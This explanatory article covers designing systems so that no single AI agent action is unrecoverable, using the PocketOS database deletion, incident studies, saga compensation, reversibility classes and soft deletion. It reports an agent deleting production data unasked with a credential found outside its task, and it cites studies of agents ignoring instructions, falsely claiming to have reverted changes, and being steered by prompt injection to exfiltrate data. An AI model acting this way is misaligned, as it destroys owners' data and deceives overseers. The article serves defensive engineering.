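# Designing infrastructure so that no single AI action is unrecoverable

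## What it means for an action to be recoverable

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to act on computer systems, with credentials that someone has given it or that it has found. Companies use agents to write and run code, edit files, manage cloud servers and send messages, often without anyone approving each step. Some mistakes in this work can destroy data. Designing for recoverability means setting up the surrounding systems so that somebody can repair the damage from any single action the agent takes. Most of the methods are older than AI agents: backups, undo periods, changes that wait for review, and narrow permissions.

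Governments have started to recommend this approach specifically for AI agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which US and other partner agencies co-signed, describes agents as systems that plan and act without human intervention. It advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to plan for it, "prioritizing resilience, reversibility, and risk containment over efficiency gains" (quoted by the security association ASIS International).

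An action here means a single tool call. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) describes how these calls work. The model writes a structured request, a program called the harness carries it out (for example, by running a command or contacting a remote service), and the result goes back to the model, which then makes its next request. A session can include hundreds of these calls. When the agent works on someone's own machine, it has that person's privileges.

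### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026 (the date given in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026), a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Crane, described the incident in detail the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, before anyone knew whether the data would be recovered.

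The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system kept separate from the live one, when it ran into a credential mismatch. A credential is a secret, such as a password or an access token, that tells a system who is calling and what the caller may do. Although nobody had asked for a deletion, the agent decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of disk storage that PocketOS rented from its hosting company, Railway.

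The agent needed a Railway token to delete a volume, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave authority over everything else in the account. According to Crane, nobody at the company knew this. The agent used the token to send a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. The request consisted of the command `volumeDelete` and the ID of a volume. Railway's system checked the token and deleted the volume, which held the production data, without asking for confirmation. Crane says the whole thing took nine seconds.

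When asked afterwards for its reasons, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would stay inside the test environment and had not checked. This is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model will produce a plausible reason on request whether or not that reason influenced the action.

The newest backup PocketOS could reach was three months old. The company restored it and resumed operating with three months of bookings and sign-ups missing. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the staff had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping clients rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces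 a 27 April message in which Crane relays word from Railway's chief executive that Railway had since recovered the data.

Crane and Railway disagree about the backups. In Crane's account, Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, so one call destroyed the original and the copies together. Crane cites a line in Railway's documentation, and as of December 2026 Railway's *Backups* still lists the caveat that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, in addition to any backups customers schedule themselves, and that the API call set off a chain of deletions that made the backups "look unavailable" in the customer's control panel.

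The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Both parties agree that PocketOS had no recent copy it could restore itself, and the full recovery shows that Railway had one. Abdelwahab does not say which copy the restored data came from. PocketOS could not use that backup during the three days before the recovery, because only Railway could find it.

The agent had used Railway's API, which erased deleted volumes immediately, while the web dashboard had always held them for 48 hours first. Railway then changed the API to apply the same 48-hour delay, and it now also delays deletion of the backups.

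PocketOS's rescue did not mean that other customers could expect the same. In a later support thread (shkumbin, in *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request*), Railway told another customer, "We don't recover data lost to user-initiated actions." Whether an action is recoverable has to depend on something more reliable than how hard a provider decides to try or how much publicity the case gets.

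### Recovery point, recovery time, recovery window

Three quantities describe how well a system can come back, and people often mix them up.

The recovery point is the moment to which someone can restore the data. Everything written after it is lost. PocketOS's recovery point was three months before the deletion until Railway stepped in. If Abdelwahab is right that the customer got everything back, the recovery point then moved to roughly the moment of the deletion.

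Recovery time is how long it takes to get the system working again. PocketOS was running on old data within about a day, and Railway had the full data by the third day.

The recovery window is the period after an action during which someone can still undo it. For a volume deleted through Railway's API, the window was zero on 24 April and 48 hours a few days later.

Organisations usually set the first two as targets in advance. The University of Cambridge's *Backups and Restoring Data*, an internal engineering guide, defines the recovery point objective as the most data the university is prepared to lose, expressed as a length of time. (*RPO*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as a point in time.) The recovery time objective is the longest acceptable wait for a working service, counted from when someone invokes recovery. This excludes the hours before anyone notices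 a problem. With agents, those hours can be the larger part of the delay, so they are worth tracking separately.

The Cambridge engineers say that one service can have several pairs of figures for lost work and recovery time, depending on what has gone wrong. If a user makes a bad change in GitLab, the system that stores their code, the version history can restore the earlier state immediately with practically no loss. If the whole GitLab installation disappears, the engineers must restore the daily backup, which takes about 15 hours and can lose up to 24 hours of work. They warn against quoting the figures for the first case when the second applies.

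An agent's credential determines which pair of figures applies. An agent that can only submit changes to code falls under the first pair. If the same agent is given a token that can delete the installation, the 24-hour and 15-hour figures apply, even if its task is the same and nobody intends it to delete anything.

### The design goal

An action is recoverable if someone can repair its damage, within a stated loss and a stated time, by means the agent does not control. The goal for a whole system is then that this holds for every action the agent's credentials allow. Write *A* for the set of those actions, *L* for the loss the owner will accept and *T* for the time. The requirement is:

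for every action *a* in *A*: loss(*a*) ≤ *L* and repair time(*a*) ≤ *T*

Each part of the definition excludes something that went wrong at PocketOS. "Every action the credentials allow" means that the list comes from the permission system and any credentials the agent could find, regardless of why someone created them. If a domain token can delete volumes, *A* includes volume deletion. "Stated" means that someone has written the figures down beforehand and, preferably, tested them. The Cambridge engineers list the recovery time of one of their databases as "to be confirmed" until they have measured it in a restore test. "By means the agent does not control" excludes a backup that the same call or token can destroy.

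Some actions fail the test no matter what infrastructure is in place. Zhong and colleagues observe that once someone has read a leaked credential, nobody can undo that. The only way to meet the goal is to remove such actions from *A*.

An agent's expected harm is the sum, over its possible actions, of each action's probability times the damage it would do. Better training, clearer instructions and warnings in the prompt aim to make damaging actions less likely. Requiring recoverability instead limits the damage, in particular the most that any single action can do, and the requirement applies however unlikely the action is.

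Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls a day, and each call independently has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying a live database. Over a year of 365,000 calls, the chance of at least one such event is about 31 per cent. If the agent were ten times less likely to make this error on each call, the yearly chance would drop to about 3.6 per cent. But if the last usable backup were three months old, the event would still destroy three months of records. Hourly backups that the agent cannot reach would cut the loss to an hour of records without changing the likelihood of the event.

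Crane stresses that PocketOS used the most expensive model tier and had written safety rules into the project's configuration. The rules the agent recited after the event included one against running destructive commands that the user had not requested. Public reports commonly describe instructions that a model did not follow, including 56 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. In 38 the model ignored the instruction, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the model's working context as a long session was compressed (a report can count under both). Zhong and colleagues remark that a better model alone would not solve the second problem. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found broken constraints or instructions in 221 of 547 failures of coding tools, more than any other kind.

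Care still matters. A restoration that takes 15 hours is tolerable once a year but ruinous once a week, so an agent that kept causing recoverable disasters would still be useless. But care cannot limit the worst-case damage, because even a very unlikely action stays in *A* as long as the credential permits it.

### The window must outlast the noticing

Where recovery depends on a window, there is a simple condition for it to work:

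recovery window > time to notice + time to decide and act

"Act" here means starting the undo. Once somebody has pressed the button in time, the rest belongs to the recovery time.

If an agent deletes a Railway volume at 18:00 on the Friday before a three-day holiday weekend, the 48-hour window for restoring it closes at 18:00 on Sunday. The staff return at 9:00 on Tuesday, 87 hours after the deletion, and need perhaps two more hours to work out what happened and agree to restore, so they would need a window of about 89 hours. A 96-hour window would be enough, as would a Friday evening alert to someone who has the authority to restore the volume and is willing to answer the phone.

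The condition would easily have held on 24 April if the API had offered any recovery window, because Crane was writing to Railway's executives within ten minutes. Other customers have been slower. In the support thread *Need to restore a deleted project with production data*, a Railway customer asked for help restoring the database behind a client's live shop, which held about 88 products and their order history. The customer knew only that it had been deleted between 7 and 10 May 2026. A Railway employee replied that the 48 hours were over and the project could not be recovered.

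Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether and when users noticed the damage an agent had done, users noticed at once in 83 per cent, later in 10 per cent and never in 8 per cent. A guarantee about the worst case has to be based on the slow cases. In one of these, from Al Hasan and Biswas's collection, a developer asked an agent to set up cloud infrastructure for a 35-megabyte development dataset, and the agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month. The developer found out six months later from a bill for $2,400. The cases that users never noticed were mostly silent thefts of credentials, which security researchers reported, and no recovery window is long enough for those.

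Operators also cannot rely on the agent to report a problem. Zhong and colleagues found that, in 68 per cent of the reports where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as though nothing had happened, and in another 11 per cent it gave a false account. Al Hasan and Biswas count 86 failures in which an agent claimed to have done something, such as reverting a change, without evidence that it had. The time it takes to notice a problem therefore depends on people and on monitoring outside the agent.

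### How often the damage has been permanent

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. They excluded duplicates and any report in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Most of the reports (205) came from GitHub, where developers host code and report bugs, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US government's database of software vulnerabilities. The researchers classified 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits (someone had demonstrated a working attack) and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They then analysed the impact of the 207 incidents and exploits.

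Of the reports whose recoverability could be established, 40 per cent involved unrecoverable losses: 23 per cent were total, such as personal files with no backup, and 17 per cent were partial, such as work the user had not yet saved to version control. Another 29 per cent took substantial effort to repair. The remaining 31 per cent were easy to repair, often with a single command that restores the last saved version. The outcome therefore depended on more than the agent's action. For example, an overwritten file is easy to restore only if a saved version exists.

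Al Hasan and Biswas started with 16,586 GitHub issues about 13 AI coding systems. Three language models voted on which ones looked relevant, leaving 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as real safety failures in ordinary use, with no attacker involved. Data loss occurred in 170 of them, or 31.1 per cent. They rated 150 failures "critical", which they define as immediate, irreversible harm. But this is not a count of permanent losses, because the scale combines damage with the effort of repair. Their examples of critical harm are 3,000 deleted lines of working code, which may be retrievable from version control, and a $2,400 cloud bill, which is a loss of money that can be replaced.

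Adding the two collections together would be a mistake because they may well contain some of the same events. Both draw heavily on GitHub issues, many about the same product, Claude Code.

Reading either percentage as a rate would be a worse mistake, because a rate needs a denominator, here the number of times agents acted, and public reports don't provide one. Al Hasan and Biswas say they cannot estimate the probability of failure for any task. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, from 487 catalogued disclosures, that the counts depend on who publishes and that safeguards that work are seldom reported. They also show that the choice of sources matters. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 24 per cent involved real harm to someone, but the share rises to 40 per cent without the ten websites that supplied the most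 records.

The 40 per cent figure probably overstates the share of all mishaps that end in permanent loss, because someone who repairs a mistake in ten seconds has little reason to write about it. The total number of losses may still be underreported, because companies that lose data internally have good reasons to keep quiet.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API and judged 0.8 per cent of the actions irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 actions, most of them presumably intended and harmless. At that rate, a session of 200 calls would contain about 1.6 irreversible actions on average. The estimate covers only one company's models, and Claude classified each call separately, without information about the customer's wider system. That missing information is a serious limitation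 for deletions. A `volumeDelete` request to Railway looks the same today as it did on 24 April, but Railway has since added a 48-hour window in which the deletion can be undone.

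## Actions that can be restored, compensated or neither

Railway can now fully restore a deleted volume within its 48-hour window. Many actions cannot be reversed this way. If an agent emails the wrong price list to a customer, the company can send a correction, but the customer has still seen the prices.

Engineers distinguish two kinds of repair. Restoration brings back the exact earlier state, for example by recovering yesterday's version of a file. Compensation later offsets an effect without restoring that state, for example through a refund. An effect is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state and no compensation would be adequate. Whether compensation is adequate is a matter of judgement, and the person who suffered the effect may set a higher standard than the company that caused it.

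### Sagas

Compensation became a formal technique in database research. An ordinary database transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all disappear. Databases commonly achieve this by locking the affected records until the transaction ends, so that nobody else can change them. Locks are tolerable for a fraction of a second, but a job that ran for hours would block everyone else. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a job into a series of short transactions, called a saga. Each step takes effect immediately, releases its locks, and has a compensating step that offsets it. If the saga cannot finish, the system runs the compensating steps for the steps already completed, starting with the most recent.

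With steps T1, T2, T3 and compensating steps C1, C2, C3, a saga that fails at its third step runs like this:

T1, T2, T3 (fails), C2, C1

T3 needs no compensation because a failed transaction leaves no changes behind.

Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, uses a holiday booking as its example. The system reserves a flight, reserves a rental car and takes payment, and only then confirms the two reservations. If the bank declines the customer's card, the system cancels the car reservation and then the flight reservation. If the airline charges $30 for the cancellation, the travel company is left $30 worse off than before. Other travellers also couldn't book the seat for a few minutes, and one of them may have bought a more expensive ticket as a result.

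Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software designers, says that compensating steps don't have to run in exact reverse order and that undoing everything is sometimes the wrong response. If a customer has booked three flights and the chosen hotel is full, it is better to offer another hotel than to cancel the flights, and the customer should decide.

Some steps have no compensating step. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* calls the point of no return the "pivot". The system can compensate for the steps before the pivot. It can't go back after that point, so the remaining steps must be safe to repeat until they succeed. In the holiday booking, the payment could be the pivot, with the two confirmations after it.

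If the connection drops during a card payment, the system doesn't know whether the customer has paid. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error message doesn't settle this. A refund would be wrong if no money had moved, and a second attempt could charge the customer twice. Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems*, write that the system has little choice but to resend the request. This is safe only if the payment service recognises the repeat and processes the payment once.

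Compensation can fail halfway. Microsoft advises designers to record its progress, make every compensating step safe to repeat, and alert a person when repeated attempts don't work.

The developers of a travel site can write C1 and C2 at the same time as T1 and T2, but an agent chooses its steps as it runs. SagaLLM, a framework that applies sagas to agents, uses a language model to work out which call would compensate for an earlier one and with what inputs. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that the model can hallucinate both the call and its inputs. A wrong compensating call can do further damage because it also runs with real credentials. Developers can reduce the risk by specifying the compensation for each tool before the agent starts.

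### Classes of reversibility

All of this assumes that somebody knows which actions can be compensated. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a common set of labels, R0 to R4, that software can assign to a tool call before it runs. The examples below are real tools for Git, which keeps the version history of code, and SQLite, a small database, with the labels the paper gives them.

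| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Show the code changes that are ready to save in Git | Act |
| R1, restorable | The actor puts back the exact earlier state | Save a version in Git | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Create a database table | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
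| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Clear Git's list of changes that are ready to save | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or compensate for it | Run any command that writes to a database | Never act alone |

R3 also covers changes to access rights, credentials, availability and physical state. Exact restoration, which R1 requires, depends on three conditions:

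- Someone recorded the full earlier state, in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- The actor may write that state back without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An action may not be restorable even if a log of every change contains the full earlier state. The agent may lack permission to write the old values back, or a customer may already have acted on the new ones.

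An action's class depends on both the tool and the details of the call. A call takes the class of its worst effect, and an unrecognised call counts as R4. Waghmare and Sufi warn against shortcuts such as treating every database command that begins with SELECT as a read, because such a command can invoke functions that do more than read. An operator can lower an edit of a private file to R1 by having the system save a copy first, but if the copy fails, the edit keeps its original class. Saving a copy cannot lower the class of a disclosure.

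These classes do not correspond exactly to recoverability, which requires a repair by means the agent does not control. PocketOS got its data back only because Railway's staff found a copy, so the deletion was R3 at best, even though people outside the agent's control repaired it. An R1 label does not guarantee recoverability either, because an agent that can restore a file from a saved copy may also be able to delete the copy.

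Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, arrived at a similar scheme from a different problem: users who change their minds while an agent is halfway through a task. They use four classes. "Idempotent" actions only read. A reversible action *a* has an exact inverse *a*⁻¹, so that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world unchanged:

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ identity

A compensable action has no inverse, but a later action can bring about an acceptable state. An irreversible action has no compensation, or compensating for it would take too many resources. Apart from the missing R3, these classes roughly match those of Waghmare and Sufi. The name "idempotent" is unfortunate because engineers normally use it for any action that is safe to repeat, such as deleting a particular file.

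Zhai and colleagues argue that reversibility limits how far an agent can adapt. If a new instruction conflicts with an earlier action that is compensable, someone must bear the burden of compensating for it. If the earlier action is irreversible, nobody can fully satisfy the instruction. The proof follows directly from the definitions and adds little to them, but its practical consequence is useful. A better model cannot recall a delivered email. Only different tools, such as a booking service that offers cancellation, can reduce the burden.

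In 1,008 trials, the model DeepSeek-V3 worked on simulated tasks such as planning a trip. When the user changed the request, the method being tested went back to just before the earliest conflicting step and continued from there. The results were about as good as those from starting over, with 14.6 times fewer wasted steps. Because the simulated tools were already classified, the trials don't show whether anyone can classify real tools correctly.

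The two schemes disagree about sending email, one of the most common things an agent can do. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026) similarly treats a cancellation message after a mistaken notification as compensation. Waghmare and Sufi, however, classify delivering content to outsiders as R4. Each view is right about a different effect of the email. A correction can repair a false belief, such as the wrong meeting time, but it cannot make recipients forget the contents of an attached salary list. Whether an email can be compensated therefore depends more on its contents than on the act of sending it.

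*POLAR* (2026) scores each action from 0 to 1 by how well its effects could be repaired. An action with an exact inverse scores the full weight *w*, one whose compensation loses a fraction *l* of the value scores *w*(1 − *l*), and an external side effect scores 0. With *w* = 1, a booking with a 10 per cent cancellation fee would score 0.9. An action that is reversible only under a certain condition scores 0 once that condition no longer holds. The score is easy to compare with a threshold, but someone still has to estimate the loss.

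### Hard cases

Deleting a public post after people have read it removes neither their knowledge nor their screenshots. Publishing is therefore R4, even when the post is easy to delete. If a post was up for ten seconds and no person or automated reader opened it, deleting it did restore the earlier state, but an operator would struggle to prove that nobody had opened it. Notifications make some actions harder to classify. For example, changing a shared calendar entry may send an email to everyone invited. Waghmare and Sufi ignore such incidental messages and classify the change itself, but they concede that where to draw the line needs clearer guidance.

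Restoring a file can overwrite a colleague's later work. Waghmare and Sufi simulated an agent's edit to each of four text files, followed in some tests by another person's edit. They then tried three ways of undoing the agent's change. One was a merge, which compared the saved original with the agent's version and the current one. The results were the same for all four files.

| After the agent's edit | Put back the saved file | Put it back only if nobody has edited since | Merge |
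|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores it | Restores it | Restores it |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

Leaving the file alone repairs nothing, but it loses nothing either, and a person can then sort out the conflict.

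Restoring an old number can also erase later changes. Stonebraker and colleagues consider a shop's stock record. Suppose it reads 10, an agent's order lowers it to 9, and another customer's order then lowers it to 8. Cancelling the agent's order by restoring the old value of 10 would erase the other customer's reservation. Adding one to the current value gives 9, which is correct.

Reversing a faulty step after later steps have run can give the wrong result. If a salary of $1,000 rises by 10 per cent and then by $5, it reaches $1,105. Dividing by 1.1 to cancel the first raise gives $1,004.55, but without that raise the salary would have been $1,005. Stonebraker and colleagues propose that a repair should give the same result as going back to the start and rerunning everyone else's steps without the faulty one. If another process acted on the wrong value, meeting this standard also means undoing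 that process's work.

**A database table that leaves a trace.** Waghmare and Sufi had a tool create a table in SQLite, and they then dropped (deleted) it. This usually returned the database to its earlier state. But if the table numbered its rows automatically, SQLite had also created an internal table to keep count, and that empty table remained. It is harmless, but it is why creating a table is R2 rather than R1. They found a more serious problem when someone added a row before the drop. The row was deleted with the table, and the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so comparing the two states would not have revealed the loss.

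In tests, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box when a closed tab was reopened. Safari did not, although the test setups differed. None of the three restored unsaved text in a rich-text editor. A fixed label for "close a tab" as restorable or not will therefore be wrong for some users.

Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference site for software designers, points out that reversing a bank transfer leaves two transfers on the record, the mistaken one and the one that offsets it. The balance is right again, but the customer may have missed a rent payment in the meantime. A refund also depends on who now holds the money. If an agent pays the wrong supplier and the supplier is honest, recovering the money takes a few phone calls, and the payment is R3. If the recipient is a fraudster who has emptied the account, the same payment is R4. A payment's class can therefore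 change between when the agent makes it and when somebody notices the mistake. Zhai and colleagues list a settled financial transaction as irreversible and a ticket that can be cancelled for a fee as compensable.

### Labels on real tools

Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard under which a program called a server offers tools to an agent's client software. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, they indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes may be destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. Clients are supposed to treat a tool without hints as if each hint had its riskiest value, but they vary in how strictly they do so.

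A server can label a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. The Model Context Protocol's reference page for programmers, *Class ToolAnnotations*, therefore says that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on hints such as this label if they come from an untrusted server. Today, clients mainly use hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation.

Even accurate hints omit what recovery would take. To find out how much this matters, Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They put 333 tools (62.1 per cent) in R0, the class for tools that change nothing, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 (21.5 per cent) in R4. The R4 tools, which are irreversible in the worst case, make up more than half of the 203 tools that change anything.

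The hints can be translated into a class for 481 of the tools, and this class differs from the registry class for 118 of them (24.5 per cent). The hints gave a stricter class for 85 of these and a laxer one for 33. No combination of hints translates into R2, so the hints cannot indicate that a compensation exists. For 61 tools, using the hints instead of the registry would change whether the agent has to ask permission. For 20 of these, the hints would let it proceed where the registry class requires approval.

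Waghmare and Sufi then replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see where their guard software would have paused to ask a person. In 949 of these runs, the agent read material containing an attacker's instructions. The attack succeeded in 47, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of those. The guard would have paused before all 29 actions, while a simpler rule based on the difference between reading and writing would have triggered a pause before 18. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have paused 1,904 times and the simpler rule would have triggered 1,895 pauses.

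The guard catches 11 more attacks and asks nine more questions. All 11 come from one rule. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats fetching a web page as a possible leak, because the request can carry data out. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web fetches as ordinary reads, the number of attacks caught fell back to 18. The gain is therefore evidence for watching outbound channels, but little evidence for the five classes themselves. Asking for approval also doesn't guarantee that an attack is stopped. The guard would have interrupted more than one in five calls in the harmless runs, and people who approve that many requests may well approve a harmful one.

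The labels are the weakest part of the study. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with AI assistance, and only Sufi reviewed them. Sufi rated 148 of the 150 sampled tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of the ratings (50.7 per cent) matched the draft, while 67 were higher and six lower. Thirty-one sampled tools had the draft label R1, but Sufi put only two tools in that class. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

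The disagreement rate for the whole registry is probably lower than half, because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only a tenth of the read-only ones. The direction of the disagreement is more worrying, because the draft labels mostly looked too optimistic on second review. Anyone who adopts these labels should check the lenient ones first.

### How many actions are irreversible

Zhai and colleagues estimate a task's exposure from the share of its tools that are compensable or irreversible, which assumes that agents use all their tools equally often. If an agent picked tools from the registry at random, a session of 200 calls would include an average of 43 calls to R4 tools. At the 0.8 per cent rate that Anthropic measured, the same session would include only one or two irreversible actions. This difference suggests that the estimates can be very inaccurate.

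Part of the gap comes from Anthropic's method of measurement. The calls date from late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude judged each one based on the operator's instructions and the conversation so far. Long coding sessions weigh heavily because each contributes many calls, and software engineering made up nearly half the sample. An agent that handles customer service would presumably send more emails and edit fewer files.

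For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying data, but they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where possible. They also could not tell real actions from simulated ones, and they believe many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were security tests.

The share also depends on the definition. Zhai and colleagues would count Anthropic's example, an email to a customer, as compensable, so the share would be lower under their definition, perhaps much lower.

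### Effects that no backup repairs

When an effect can be neither restored nor compensated for, designers have to prevent it or limit its consequences. The oldest rule is to put the irreversible step last in its workflow. Stonebraker and colleagues reach this conclusion using the example of dispensing money from a cash drawer. A process with two irreversible steps has to be split into two workflows. Microsoft similarly advises designers to allow irreversible steps only after all critical checks have succeeded.

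An agent that plans as it goes has no fixed last step. *Cordon* (2026) handles this by holding back external effects until the end of the task. If the agent asks to send an email, the system stores the request, which is as harmless as saving a draft. When the task ends, the system checks the whole set of changes and effects and either releases or blocks them. The method doesn't suit a task that depends on the recipient's answer, because the agent cannot continue until somebody releases the message. A waiting period before sending is a cruder alternative, and it works only if someone spots the mistake in time.

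Holding messages does little to protect secrets if the agent has other ways to send data out. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. With all three in place, an attacker who controls some of the content can instruct the agent to read the data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents the attack. The Model Context Protocol blog recommends network controls or sandboxing (running the agent in a closed environment) for anyone who needs a guarantee, because hints are not enforced. A network rule that lets the agent contact only a few approved addresses works regardless of what the agent has read, but data can still leak through an approved address if outsiders can read what the agent posts there.

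After a leak, the owner can sometimes make the secret worthless. If an agent posts an access token in a public forum, the owner should revoke it, issue a new one and search the logs for anything done with the old token in between. Revoking the token stops further use but doesn't recover data that an intruder has already copied. Tokens that expire after an hour limit the exposure even if nobody notices the leak. Nobody can reissue a medical history or an unpublished design, so the outbound controls have to prevent such data from leaking at all.

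Many card payments have two stages. The merchant first obtains an authorisation, which reserves the money, and collects it later. If an agent can only reserve money, someone else can cancel a mistaken payment before any money moves. Bank transfers and cryptocurrency payments usually have no reservation stage, so the operator has to build one, for instance by letting the agent prepare transfers that a person releases. A low spending limit caps the loss if a mistaken payment still goes through.

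Physical damage is rarer in the records so far. One of the riskiest groups of tool calls in Anthropic's sample involved moving containers of reactive chemicals and metallic sodium, which reacts violently with water, in laboratories, though these calls may have been simulated. Restoring the control software from a backup doesn't repair a burnt laboratory, and money is poor compensation for an injury. Waghmare and Sufi put changes of physical state in R3, which suits a valve that someone can turn back, but a fire belongs in R4. The protection has to be built into the equipment, as a limit on force or speed or an interlock that physically blocks a dangerous movement whatever the command.

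Encrypted data is unreadable without its key, which is often only 32 bytes long. If an agent destroys the only copy of a key, every copy of the data becomes unreadable at once, including the backups at other sites, so an attacker may target the keys instead of the backups. Keeping a second copy of the key where the agent's credentials can't reach it would allow the data to be recovered.

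## Soft deletion

Whether a deletion can be reversed depends mostly on how the storage software carries it out. Soft deletion marks data as deleted and hides it, but keeps it for a set period during which someone can restore it. Hard deletion removes the data at once, so it can be recovered only from a copy stored elsewhere.

### How it works

Suppose a car rental company keeps its bookings in a database table and wants to be able to restore deleted ones for 30 days. The developers add a column called `deleted_at`, which is empty for every live booking. The rest works as follows:

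1. An agent deletes booking 1042 at 14:05 on 3 March. The application writes that time into the booking's `deleted_at` column and leaves the rest of the row alone.
2. Ordinary searches return only rows in which `deleted_at` is empty, so the booking disappears from the staff's screens and from the agent's own results.
3. If the deletion was a mistake, a support tool can empty the column again, and the booking reappears as it was.
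4. Every night, a program called a purge job destroys the rows whose `deleted_at` is more than 30 days old. It destroys booking 1042 on the night after 2 April.
5. Only the purge job's account has permission to remove rows. The agent's account can mark them but not destroy them.

An error in the purge job can destroy live data, so the job needs its own checks. *Architecting a Centralized Platform for Data Deletion at Netflix* describes the checks that Arvind, Liu and their colleagues built. One job searches backup copies for rows that are due for destruction. A second job compares that list with more recent data, because someone may have restored a row since the backup.

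Netflix's main database, Cassandra, keeps whichever write has the latest timestamp. Netflix therefore gives a restored row a timestamp one millisecond after the original, so that the restoration doesn't overwrite newer data.

Cassandra also writes a marker, called a tombstone, when a program issues an ordinary delete command. This isn't soft deletion, because Cassandra has no undelete command and doesn't guarantee that it will keep the hidden values for any length of time. Soft deletion also differs from a waiting period before deletion, because the data becomes unavailable immediately instead of staying in use. If PocketOS's bookings had only been hidden, the rental counters would still have had no reservations until someone restored them.

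### Google's three layers

Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter of the company's guide to running large online services, describes three places where deleted data can be kept. The first is the user's trash folder, which in Gmail keeps deleted messages for 30 days. When the user empties the trash, the application soft-deletes the contents, hiding them from the user but not from authorised staff, who can use them for purposes such as user support or recovering a hijacked account. When the application finally deletes the data, the underlying storage system can keep it for up to a few more weeks, out of the application's reach, in what Google calls lazy deletion.

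| Layer | Who can restore the data | Main purpose | Secondary purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trash folder | The user | Users' mistakes | None given |
| Soft deletion in the application | Authorised administrators | Developers' mistakes | Users' mistakes |
| Lazy deletion in the storage system | The storage provider | Mistakes by the provider's own developers | Mistakes by customers' developers |

An agent can make any of these mistakes, depending on its job. An agent that tidies a mailbox can make a user's mistakes, while one that writes the mail program's code can make a developer's. The mailbox agent can probably empty the trash too, since it acts with the user's permissions. Google makes a similar point about third-party add-ons, which can delete data in ways that a trash folder doesn't fully cover. When assessing what an agent could destroy, an operator should therefore count as protection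 only the layers below those the agent's credentials can reach.

### How long to keep deleted data

Google lists 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common retention periods for soft-deleted data. In its experience, people report or detect most account hijackings and data problems within 60 days, so it sees little reason to keep the data longer. Netflix keeps deleted rows for 30 days. Arvind says problems usually show up within a week and the remaining time is a buffer.

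The recovery window must be long enough for staff to notice a problem and decide to restore the data. If a problem takes seven days to surface and staff need one more day to agree on a restoration, the window must exceed eight days. Thirty days would be ample, but Railway's 48 hours would be six days too short.

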